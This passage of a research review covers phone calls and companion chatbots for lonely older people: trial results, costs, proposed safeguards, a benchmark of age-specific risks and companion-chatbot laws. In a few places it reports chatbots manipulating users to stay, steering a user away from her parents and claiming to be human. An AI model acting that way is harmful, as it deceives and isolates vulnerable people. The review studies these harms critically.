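- **Mindfulness:** the volunteer taught relaxation and ways of paying attention to the present moment with acceptance.
- **Befriending:** the two chatted about whatever interested the person, such as the news or holidays, and the volunteer taught no psychological skills.

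After 12 months, average loneliness on the 20-item UCLA scale was 0.73 points lower with behavioural activation than with befriending (0.16 to 1.29), and 0.72 points lower with mindfulness (0.20 to 1.24). Each difference is a standardised effect of 0.11. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from either of those groups would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the befriending group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Tang and colleagues took 2.86 points as the smallest change that matters to a person, which is roughly four times the average advantage.

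They also report effects of 0.35 and 0.43 among participants whose loneliness fell by at least 2.86 points. These figures are weak evidence about the programmes, because selecting people by how much they improved undoes the random assignment.

Even the small average advantage is uncertain. By 12 months, 61% of participants had dropped out, with rates ranging from 50% in the befriending group to 70% in the mindfulness group. When Tang and colleagues analysed only people who followed their programme, neither skill was significantly better than befriending at any point. If the skills were responsible for the advantage, one would expect these people to benefit most, though the smaller numbers also make a difference harder to detect.

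The befriending group also improved, from an average of 51.5 points at the start to 48.8 at 12 months. But HEAL-HOA can't show whether befriending caused the improvement, because every group got calls and the trial compared only what callers talked about. The trial admitted only lonely people, so regression to the mean would have lowered their scores anyway. Hong Kong also lifted its pandemic restrictions during the follow-up, which may have reduced loneliness.

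Teaching a skill might reduce loneliness partly by increasing social contact. Six months after joining, people in the skills groups scored about one point higher than the befriending group on the 30-point Lubben scale of social contact. Tang and colleagues estimate that this difference accounted for 13.5% of behavioural activation's effect on loneliness and 18% of mindfulness's. In Texas, the friendly calls produced no significant change on the same scale. A pleasant chat may comfort someone without increasing her contact with other people, but a caller who helps her plan a return to her choir might do both.

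*Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 review, concludes that nursing services should specify what happens during a call instead of treating call frequency as the intervention. The same applies to chatbots. A language model could follow a behavioural activation manual, asking what someone used to enjoy and checking a week later whether they had tried it again. But HEAL-HOA's volunteers were older people who had felt lonely themselves, and advice to go out more may be easier to take from them than from software.

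### A fellow student against a chatbot

The clearest comparison between a person and a chatbot involved students. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The students either exchanged messages with a randomly chosen fellow student, exchanged messages with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to act as an ideal supportive friend and remember earlier conversations.

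Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who messaged a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did have some effect: students reported less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, compared it to a "digital painkiller" in an interview with Hepburn, *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

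This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, where one conversation with a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as one with a stranger. The difference may be that the stranger was another online worker who disappeared after 15 minutes, while a fellow student could become a friend. When the UBC researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the peer group kept talking, compared with 14% of Sam's group and 3% of the journal writers. About a third of the peer group also exchanged contact details.

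Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students', but students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li argues that people need to give support as well as receive it. The trial didn't vary how much support students could give, so it didn't test this directly. Pairs had also met briefly in person before they began, and most students were not very lonely at the start (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*).

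Older people may well feel the same need to give something back. A widow can ask a student caller how her exams went and worry a little about the answer, but an automated caller has no such events in its life to ask about. Other parts of the result are harder to apply to older people. The students shared a campus and a stage of life, so their partners could invite them to things. A 20-year-old volunteer who phones an 80-year-old woman from another town has fewer chances to do that, and two older neighbours phoning each other would be closer to the pairs in the study. Students also have plenty of other people to talk to. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as older adults, but her trial gives no evidence either way.

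### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned older people to calls from either a person or a machine. The Seoul trial comes closest, but it tests automated calls only as an addition to human care. If human calls had an effect of 0.48 and automated calls an effect of 0.28, a trial comparing them directly would need about 390 people in each group to detect the difference with 80% power.

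In *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices*, Noufi and Ravi (2026) piloted a weekly AI call that imitated the voice of someone the participant knew. Loneliness did not change significantly, and there was no control group. Participants had difficulty with whose voice it was, rather than with the system's manner or memory, perhaps because a familiar voice made it more obvious that the real person wasn't calling.

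There is also little evidence on ordinary check-ins by people. In *Developing and Testing a Protocol for Telephone Reassurance Calls*, Minyo, Bass and colleagues (2024) note that few studies have examined whether these programmes work. Kahlon and colleagues cite earlier research in which a weekly check-in call had no effect. A person who asks a list of questions about meals and medication may therefore reduce loneliness no more than a chatbot that asks the same questions.

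### What a call costs

Human calls can cost very little or a good deal, depending mostly on whether the callers earn a wage.

| Service | Who calls | Cost per person | Approximate cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahlon and colleagues, Texas | Students with a $200 stipend | $27 in stipends | $1.60 |
| Support calls in a Texas depression trial | Paid research assistant | $241 for five calls | $48 |
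| BASIL+, England and Wales | Trained support workers | £127 for about five sessions | £25 |
| VitalityCall | AI | $44.99 a month for daily calls | $1.50 |

The $27 figure is 16 stipends divided among 120 people, each of whom was due about 17 calls. It leaves out phone bills and the cost of the staff who recruited and supervised the students. The $241 figure, from *Cost-effectiveness of Tele-delivered behavioral activation by Lay counselors for homebound older adults* (Chen, Kunik and colleagues, 2022), covers calls of up to 45 minutes to people aged 50 or over with depression. BASIL+ taught behavioural activation by phone to people over 65 with depressive symptoms (Wang, Gilbody and colleagues, 2025, *Cost-utility of behavioural activation for mitigating psychological impacts of COVID-19*). The last row is a price from a small vendor's website (VitalityCall, *Daily Senior Wellness Calls*),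 so it includes any profit but not the time of the relatives who respond to its alerts.

According to a listing on the website Autism Central, CareCalls (a different service from Naver's CareCall) charges £12 a month for repeated pre-recorded check-ins but at least £122 a month for calls by a professional carer.

It is unclear whether human calls pay for themselves by keeping people out of hospital. In the Texas depression trial, behavioural activation by video cost $904 per person, but that group's total costs, including healthcare, averaged $3,107 less than the support-call group's. Most of the difference came from hospital stays, which vary greatly between people. The published spread of costs implies a standard error of about $4,500 for the difference, so chance could easily explain the saving. In BASIL+, the average saving was £62, with a confidence interval from £120 in extra cost to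 £240 saved. A 2025 review of 53 studies, *The impact of loneliness on healthcare costs and service utilisation*, found inconsistent evidence that lonely people cost health services more than others do. Councils would be wise to budget for the calls without counting on savings elsewhere.

### Supplement, substitute or only option

The case for using software to supplement calls from people is that the two are good at different things. Software can phone everyone on Monday morning, and staff can spend their time on those who sound unwell. These roles can also be reversed. The British charity Age UK has volunteers make the friendship calls and uses software to screen them for signs of trouble, according to Microsoft's *On Age UK's telephone service for lonely seniors, friendships blossom*. About 3% of calls need further action. The software flagged one because of the word "overdrawn". Staff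 learned that the woman's former car insurer had charged her £900, and she got help with the bill.

A supplement saves little money, however, unless someone cuts the human part, and that creates pressure to turn it into a substitute.

The argument for replacing calls from people with automated ones is that the same money reaches more people. At CareCalls' prices, £1,220 a month buys live calls for 10 people or recorded calls for about 100. If live calls lowered each person's loneliness by 1 point, recorded calls would need to lower it by only 0.1 points on average to produce the same total reduction. A chatbot a tenth as effective as a person could therefore look like equally good value.

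But a fall of 0.1 points is too small for anyone to notice, and 100 unnoticeable improvements are worth less than 10 noticeable ones. The calculation also holds only if the automated calls have some effect. If they worked no better than journaling, as happened in the student trial, their low price would not make them worthwhile.

Replacing callers with chatbots would also take a benefit away from the callers, some of whom may be lonely themselves. In a survey reported in *Evaluating a Phone-Based Support Program to Address Loneliness* (Perissinotto, Kotwal and colleagues, 2022), 77% of a phone programme's staff and volunteers said they felt more connected themselves. *'Helping Alleviate Loneliness in Hong Kong Older Adults' (HEAL-HOA)* (Kwok, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a second HEAL-HOA trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 375 people aged 50 to 70 to volunteer or to an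 active control. Hernández-López and colleagues report that volunteering reduced loneliness.

The case for automated calls is strongest where no person is available to call. *'Putting Life in Years' (PLINY) telephone friendship groups research study* (Mountain, Hind and colleagues, 2014) describes a British trial that relied on a local charity to find volunteers. Of the 42 people who enquired about volunteering, 12 began training and four started making calls. At one point, 55 of the 78 older people assigned to the service had no volunteer to call them, and the trial closed early.

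Calling more people makes the shortage worse. In Jeongeup, 2,990 people signed up for CareCall. Speaking with each of them for ten minutes a week would take about 500 hours, or the full working week of 12 or 13 callers. A rural district may be unable to find or pay that many.

Still, the number of callers isn't fixed. Kahlon and colleagues recruited 16 students through mailing lists and personal contacts and paid them $200 each. In Spain, 55 nursing students completed the training and 31 made calls. A council that has installed an automated service may stop looking for human callers, because everyone on its list appears to have a caller already. It could avoid this by keeping people who get only automated calls on the waiting list for a human caller.

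## Which design safeguards have been proposed, and have they been tested?

Researchers have proposed safeguards against most of the harms described so far, but they have tested very few of them with older people. Some also have serious drawbacks. For example, limiting how often a chatbot makes contact can stop it from pestering some people but leave others with nobody checking on them.

### Unwanted contact

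The simplest safeguard lets people decide how often a system contacts them, or turn its prompts off. An and colleagues found four studies that discussed older people's wish for such control. No published trial appears to have compared automated calls on a fixed timetable with calls at a frequency people chose. The nearest evidence comes from the Texas trial of student callers, where most people kept all five weekly calls although they could have chosen fewer. But people may be more willing to keep taking calls from a friendly student than from a machine.

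Letting users choose how often the service calls is a risk for people who withdraw when they are depressed. Suppose a widower cuts his calls to one a month during a bad week in November. The service follows his choice, but it may not detect until December that he has stopped eating.

A system can also stop messaging automatically when someone doesn't reply, as Meta's test chatbots did after one unanswered message. The chatbot in *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships* (Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues, 2026) sent a gentle reminder after six hours of silence, and otherwise moved on to its next question. Nobody has tested which rule suits older people best, and a system that follows any single rule will sometimes treat an emergency as a wish to be left alone.

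### Pressure to stay, and growing attachment

In a clean ending, the system accepts a goodbye without pleading or hinting that it has more to say. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with American adults, who left much sooner after a neutral reply than after a manipulative one. The experiments did not measure whether clean endings make people less dependent over time.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a description of Replika users' "guilt and shame" at "abandoning" their companions, and suggests giving the companion a happy story about what happens to it after the user leaves. This might comfort users who know it is a story, but it could mislead those who already half believe the companion is alive.

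Other proposals aim to slow attachment. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) suggests pausing a conversation after a set time or number of messages, and prompting more breaks as use rises. Hwang and colleagues suggest showing people summaries of their past conversations and asking whether they are comfortable with how intense the relationship has become. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) recommends a cap on what a system remembers from earlier emotional conversations, because memory builds familiarity. These remain proposals. A cap on memory could also make conversations impersonal, as they were for CareCall's early users.

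There is better evidence for a less intimate manner. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Talking to a warm version instead of a cold one led to one extra case for every 23 people. Having emotional conversations instead of political ones had an effect of about the same size, and the two combined led to one extra case for every 11 people. A care call can't easily avoid emotional subjects, so its manner may be easier to change.

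These participants came from the general adult population, and the researchers tested only for an increase in risk, which makes statistical significance easier to reach than testing for a difference in either direction. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* made a similar comparison with 17 residents of two retirement villages, using one version of a robot that displayed emotions and one that did not. Most residents met both versions, so the study could not show how living with only one would affect attachment.

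For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 emotionally loaded messages to four language models and sorted the replies into those that reinforced companionship, those that maintained boundaries and those that did neither. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four. Developers who want a chatbot to keep more emotional distance therefore probably have to design it to do so.

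### Mistaking the machine for a person

Most adults don't need a label to tell them they are talking to a chatbot. In an experiment on political persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the people who saw no label still knew. Nearly 30% of them reported having seen one.

People can know that a chatbot isn't human and still become attached to it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding deepens attachment. Reminders that are meant to weaken the attachment could therefore strengthen it. They could also make an isolated person feel worse by drawing her attention to the fact that the only one who listens to her is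 not a person.

This argument rests on related research rather than a test of reminders. According to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word the reminders. The argument applies least well to confused people such as Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet a Meta chatbot.

Some projects for older people include reminders that the system is not a person. The voice agent in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) had instructions to present itself as an AI tool and not as a clinician or caregiver. The *e-VITA study protocol*, for a European and Japanese trial of a virtual coach, specifies a device that doesn't look human and requires researchers to keep reminding participants that it is technology. The researchers also monitor whether each person's use is appropriate. If few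 participants became dependent, it would be hard to tell whether the reminders or the researchers' attention had helped.

### GrandGuard: risks specific to older users

General safety filters look for messages that would be dangerous from anyone, so they can miss a request that is risky mainly because of the user's age. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. A younger adult would probably manage, but an older person who is unsteady could have a serious fall.

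Researchers compiled a list of AI risks to older people using 1,000 posts on an online forum about elder care, 25 reports of AI harming older people, and six earlier studies. They kept a risk only if it would be materially lower for a typical younger adult. The final taxonomy has 50 risks in 13 groups, under five headings: mental wellbeing, money, medicine, privacy and "toxicity", which includes manipulation, sexual exploitation and ageism.

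One of the 13 groups is "complete dependency on LLM", meaning dependency on a large language model. It covers three kinds of message:

- **Exclusive emotional reliance:** the person rejects human company in favour of the model, treats it as their only source of love or trust, or talks to it so much that their health suffers.
- **Handing over decisions:** the person wants the model to decide about money, health, law or care, and refuses human advice.
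- **Inappropriate role-play:** the person asks the model to act as a dead relative or a romantic partner.

The policy classes "I feel lonely at 70 and like talking with you" as safe, and a message asking the model to be the writer's family because he has nobody else as unsafe. The distinction is sensible, but the filter checks each message separately, so it would pass the safe message every night for a year even if the woman sending it gradually stopped seeing her friends. The role-play rule also names only dead relatives and romantic partners, so it might not cover Hyodol's "grandchild".

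To build a benchmark, three researchers wrote 500 risky messages, ten for each risk. A language model generated 10,000 more candidates, and checks by another model reduced these to 3,249. A model then rewrote each message to remove the risk while changing as little as possible. The benchmark's 10,404 items are the 3,249 risky messages, their safe versions, and 3,906 chatbot replies, half of them unsafe.

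Sixty online participants rated the severity of each group of risks, so that the benchmark could give more space to the worse ones. They rated self-harm and suicide highest, at 6.64 out of 7. They also judged 100 of the messages and 100 of the replies, and the majority view matched the benchmark's labels about 90% of the time. Fan and colleagues suggest collecting ratings from older people in future work.

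The researchers then sent 500 of the unsafe messages to ten models. A reply counted as safe only if it named the risk and avoided making it worse, so a harmless reply could fail for leaving out a warning. In a separate test, the models only had to classify each message as safe or unsafe. The last column of the table shows the results with GrandGuard's "agent", which identifies the risk in a message and adds hidden instructions for the chatbot.

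| Model | Recognised the message as unsafe | Replied safely | Replied safely with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 89.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 80.2% | 87.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.8% | 56.2% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 45.0% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 62.2% | 43.8% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.0% | 39.6% | 91.8% |
| Grok 4.1 | 42.2% | 39.2% | 90.8% |
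| gpt-oss-120b | 59.0% | 28.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% | 28.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.4% | 22.6% | 72.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 95% of the messages as unsafe but replied safely to only 45%. Most models seem to have identified the risks without acting on them, which may be why the hidden instructions helped so much. But those instructions tell the chatbot to explain the risk and avoid enabling harm, the same two things that earn credit in the test, so some of the improvement may come from telling the models how to pass.

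Existing filters caught only between 5.7% (OpenAI's moderation tool) and 38.0% (gpt-oss-safeguard-20b) of the unsafe messages. When Fan and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b a written policy, which a care home could edit to suit its residents, it caught 86.0%. They also trained another filter, Llama Guard 3, on examples from the benchmark, which raised its detection rate from 35.6% to 96.3%. Judging by the published scores, the trained filter wrongly flagged about 4% of safe messages. When they left the safe twins out of the training, it wrongly flagged nearly nine in ten.

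These figures probably overstate how well the filters work, because the test messages came from the same process as the training messages. Models from two of the tested families also served as judges, although researchers settled the judges' disagreements. The scores combine all 50 risks, so they don't show how well any model handles dependency. No older person used a chatbot with these safeguards. Newer models have since replaced several of those in the table.

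Fan and colleagues recognise that such filters could refuse harmless requests and patronise people. For example, a retired electrician who asks about a ceiling light may not want to be lectured about falls. Fan and colleagues recommend treating age as one cue among several.

### Detecting the move from reliance to overreliance

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, searched whole chat histories for signs of dependence. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. Their data were 114 histories from Character.AI or Replika, donated by 110 adults. The wider group of donors were aged 18 to 76, with an average age of 33.

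Three to five people read each history and marked 14 behaviours, which ranged from the fairly ordinary, such as sharing private details, to the more worrying, such as saying that one no longer needs to talk to anyone else. At least one behaviour appeared in 63% of the histories, but only in 9.8% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of the marked messages. The readers found harm linked to the AI relationship in 12 histories (10.5%), so most people who showed these behaviours had no visible harm.

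Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open language models could detect each behaviour. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases found) and has a maximum of 1. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met their standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. The best scores were 0.91 for trusting the AI's advice, 0.78 for emotional dependence and 0.70 for treating the AI as a genuine companion.

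The models never detected the other two behaviours, which were saying there is no need to talk to other people (five examples) and returning compulsively to the chatbot (one example). These were the rarest behaviours, but they are also the closest to displacement and to difficulty limiting use, which makes them two of the signs a care service would most want to know about.

Performance in everyday use would probably be worse. Nguyen and colleagues report the best of many set-ups for each behaviour, and picking the best one after testing tends to overstate its accuracy. They also built each test set so that one-fifth of it showed the behaviour, whereas emotional dependence appeared in only 178 of the 12,726 messages in the full data (1.4%).

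The study also provides little evidence of how reliance turns into overreliance. Of the 63 donors whose histories had usable dates, half had histories that spanned no more than a few hours. Researchers would need to follow the same people for months to observe the change.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a service screens 1,000 users with an invented detector that flags 90% of people who are dependent and 5% of people who are not. The share of flags that are correct is

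0.9d ÷ (0.9d + 0.05(1 − d))

where d is the share of users who are dependent.

| Dependent users per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Almost every flag is right if half the users are dependent, but nearly three-quarters are wrong if only 20 in 1,000 are. At 15 minutes each, following up all 67 flags in the last row would take staff about 17 hours, and the detector would still miss two dependent people.

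Acting only on people flagged two weeks running would reduce false alarms. If each week's errors were independent, the service would contact about 16 dependent people and only two or three others. In practice, the errors would not be independent. For example, a man who jokes every week that the chatbot is his best friend will probably set off the same false alarm each time.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the service responds. Nguyen and colleagues recommend mild responses to mild signs, such as asking for a person's own opinion when they keep deferring to the chatbot. They argue that a service should have stronger evidence before doing anything more intrusive, and that automated detection alone should not justify drastic steps such as cutting off access. Nobody has tested these responses. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the monitoring could become surveillance, particularly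 if a company used the results to increase engagement.

### Getting a worrying answer to a person

Escalation protects people from dangers a chatbot can't handle. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* recommends that companions direct people to outside help instead of managing a crisis alone. Korean care calls go further, because staff see the alerts and can phone or visit.

The Gyeonggi follow-ups found some older people in crisis, but they don't show whether assigning each user one named worker works better than a shared dashboard. A named worker might recognise that a particular man always sounds gloomy on Mondays. But if alerts go only to that worker, someone else has to receive them when she is on holiday.

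### Losing touch with people

Several proposals would have chatbots encourage contact with other people. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* suggests regular prompts to share a worry with a friend, a relative or a professional. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes a good companion as one that helps people build human relationships by pointing out their social successes and suggesting a concrete next step. The older Swedes in Irfan and colleagues' workshops wanted similar encouragement, including offers to call family or friends.

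Some companion chatbots instead steer users away from other people. Chen and Hiniker report that when one young woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious it was to her. However, prompts to contact people could also hurt. Many users turn to a companion because human company feels out of reach, and a man who has outlived his friends may not want a daily suggestion to ring a friend.

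Mitsuno and colleagues' chatbot gives grandparents and grandchildren something to talk about instead of telling them to talk. It sends them about five short questions a day on the messaging app LINE, timed to fit when they wake and sleep. When one of them answers, it sometimes passes on news of the other, for example that a grandson also had pasta for lunch.

They tested it for ten days with 52 pairs who lived apart. The grandparents' average age was 77. The chatbot shared family news for half the pairs and only chatted for the other half.

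- **Answering:** grandparents who got family news needed fewer reminders to reply, with a median of 0 against 1. They did not reply significantly faster or express a stronger wish to keep using the chatbot.
- **Closeness:** 14 of 26 grandparents who got news described a positive change in the relationship, compared with 4 of 26 who did not. Among grandchildren, it was 16 against 6. On a standard closeness scale, there was no significant difference in either generation.
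- **Mental health:** anxiety fell in both groups by similar amounts, and depression did not change significantly.

The written answers are encouraging, but people who knew the chatbot was sharing news might expect to feel closer. The scale results are weak evidence of no effect, because 23 of the 52 grandparents failed an attention check, leaving 29 for the analysis. Both groups had a chatbot, so the fall in anxiety may have had nothing to do with it. Mitsuno and colleagues did not measure loneliness or whether the pairs phoned or visited each other more.

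The design also depends on having a willing grandchild, and it reduces privacy. Participants knew in advance that the chatbot might share parts of their conversations, but a grandmother who mentions spending the day at home may not want her grandson to worry about it. Mitsuno and colleagues say that people would need finer control over what the chatbot passes on before it could cover more personal subjects.

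*Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that joins a group chat between loved ones and guides them through shared memories. It speaks when they give it a command, and makes playful references to not being human, such as enjoying its "virtual garden". Its designers expect this to limit attachment because the conversation is about the people rather than the bot. This is plausible, though some participants wished the chatbot were more human-like.

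### Building abilities in place of companionship

In *From digital companionship to capability building*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that companionship is too narrow a goal for a chatbot. They draw on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges wellbeing by what people are able to do and be. On this view, a chatbot should help older people think through decisions, manage their feelings, take part in social life and use digital services.

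The difference between giving support and building an ability is clearest with emotions. A chatbot that calms a widow every night supports her, but it builds an ability only if she learns a way to calm herself without it. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring whether people use such strategies independently and need less reassurance from the AI. These measures would also help to detect dependence.

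The paper acknowledges that chatbots can also erode people's abilities, by thinking for them or replacing human contact. Its argument is conceptual, and its six propositions have not yet been tested. One is that chatbots improve wellbeing by first improving abilities. Evidence that people felt better without first becoming more able would count against that proposition.

The Hong Kong trial of volunteers' phone calls gives the argument little support, because teaching a skill worked at most slightly better than friendly chat. One could also reasonably object that some people just want company. An 88-year-old who enjoys talking about football may not want to improve himself, and Zhou and colleagues accept that some people will gain no useful ability from a chatbot.

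### Consent that lapses, and services that end

Repeated consent means asking people again whether they still want the service. It matters most when memory fails or the system changes. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), most participants with memory impairment imagined family conversations about how an AI agent's role should change as they declined. Caregivers wanted to control the agent because they felt ultimately responsible. A family review would therefore not settle whose wishes should prevail.

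Consent is also harder to maintain when no other person is present. *Let's make up a story*, a study of a storytelling robot with a human operator, warns that users and families may not understand why an autonomous robot collects data or what it does with them. None of this work tests how often to ask for consent again. Asking too often would be tedious, and someone with dementia might lose calls she enjoys because she can no longer explain that she wants them.

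Ending a service can distress its users. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. *Living with a robot at home* describes a Canadian care resident who said "I have a friend and he left" after staff removed a robot used for video visits. Another resident expected to manage well because he could ring his family on the phone beside his bed.

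Researchers create this risk too. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that people who get a companion through a study may grieve when it ends. The e-VITA protocol has an exit strategy, but its first points are general, such as explaining risks and using robots to assist people instead of replacing them. They don't cover what staff should do on the day the device is removed. No published trial appears to have compared a gradual, explained ending with an abrupt one for older people. A gradual ending also costs money, which a service that is closing is likely to have run out of.

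The table gives the best available evidence for each safeguard and its main cost.

| Safeguard | Status | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact limits set by the user | Untested | Older people ask for control | A withdrawn person may go unreached |
| Stopping after silence | Untested | Different systems use different rules | Silence may mean an emergency |
| Breaks and limits on memory | Untested | Proposals | Interrupted or impersonal conversations |
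| Clean endings | Tested elsewhere | American adults leave sooner | Someone who wanted to talk may leave too soon |
| Less intimate manner | Tested elsewhere | Less "wanting without liking" among British adults | A duller companion |
| Reminders that it is a machine | Untested against dependence | Most adults already know | May distress isolated people |
| GrandGuard's filters and agent | Tested elsewhere | Mostly AI-generated messages | Needless refusals and patronising warnings |
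| Overreliance detectors | Tested elsewhere | Chats donated by adults averaging 33 | False alarms and surveillance |
| Escalation to staff | Tested with older people | Programme results without a comparison group | Staff time and less privacy |
| Prompts towards human contact | Untested | Proposals | May hurt people who have nobody to call |
| Sharing family news | Tested with older people | Mixed results over ten days | Less privacy; needs a willing relative |
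| Building abilities | Untested | Conceptual argument | May not suit people who want company |
| Repeated consent | Untested | Interviews and proposals | Tedium, or loss of a service someone enjoys |
| Planned ending | Untested | Reports of distress after losing a companion | Staff time and money as funding ends |

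## What do laws require of companion chatbots for older users?

As of December 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots in New York, California, China, the European Union or South Korea generally have to make clear that the user is dealing with a machine. New York, California and China also require them to respond when someone talks about suicide. Very few rules concern how often a chatbot contacts adults or whether its designers try to keep them talking.

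### New York: unprompted questions are part of the definition

New York's law has been in force since November 2025. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an "AI companion" is a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

- keeping information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones and encourage continued use;
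- asking questions about emotions that the user did not prompt;
- sustaining a dialogue about personal matters.

ElliQ does all of these. CareCall would probably qualify if a New York agency bought it, now that it has long-term memory, though its earlier version might not have. Proactive contact therefore helps bring a system under the law, but the law doesn't restrict such contact. The law exempts customer service, internal business tools and systems sold mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, but has no exemption for care services or for systems that are free to users.

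The duties apply to the "operator", defined as a person, partnership, association, firm or business entity that operates or provides the companion. The definition does not list government agencies, so Intuition Robotics, not New York's Office for the Aging, is probably responsible for the robots the agency gives away.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, published on Public.law, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Operators must also tell users that they are interacting with AI at the start of a session and every three hours after that, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. The statute lets operators limit the opening notice to once a day, so ElliQ's owners need not hear it every time they speak to the device. The state's attorney general can seek penalties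 of up to $15,000 a day.

These duties don't cover most of the dangers that care calls are meant to detect. If a woman says she hasn't eaten since Tuesday, the operator doesn't have to tell anyone. Even if she mentions suicide, the operator only has to refer her to a crisis service.

### California: a test based on the reasonable person

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This definition is broader than New York's because it doesn't require the system to ask unprompted questions. Robots that only coo or beep,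 such as PARO and LOVOT, fall outside the definition because they have no language interface.

SB 243 exempts stand-alone smart speakers, but only those that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. ElliQ's maker would struggle to claim this exemption for a robot it sells as a companion. The law doesn't exempt publicly funded services. It defines an operator as any "person" who makes a companion chatbot platform available in the state, but doesn't specify whether that includes a county running its own service.

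For adults, operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. A phone call in a natural voice might well require disclosure, while a lamp-like robot on a table probably would not. Because the test depends on what a reasonable person would think, it does little to protect someone with dementia who believes the robot is a person.

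Operators must also have a protocol for suicidal users of any age and publish its details. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports can't include personal information and need not break the figures down by age, so they may not show how many of those users were older people.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because the claims could be large. The right is less useful to an isolated person who has nobody to notice the violation or help them find a lawyer.

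### Protections that end at 18

SB 243 gives further protection only to users the operator knows are minors. The operator must always tell these users that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. It does not have to remind an 80-year-old who talks to the same chatbot all afternoon.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of New York, California and Hawaii, which are already in effect, with nine that take effect in 2027. All 12 require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring reasonable measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence.

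Washington's law, which starts in 2027, has one stricter rule that covers adults. Providers will have to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, as Meta's chatbot did to Thongbue Wongbandue. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

A newer California law, SB 1119, goes much further for children. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the governor approved it on 10 September 2026 and its main duties begin in July 2027. Companion chatbots open to children will have to switch off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default, and limit use to an hour per session and two hours a day. Operators will also have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child return frequently or encouraging reliance on it for emotional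 support.

These protections are close to those researchers have proposed against emotional dependence, and some adults will get them by accident. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the protections to everyone, though it can change the default settings for someone it actually knows to be an adult. A 75-year-old might therefore find a companion app's notifications switched off by default. A care service that checks ages and enrols only older people would avoid nearly all of these duties.

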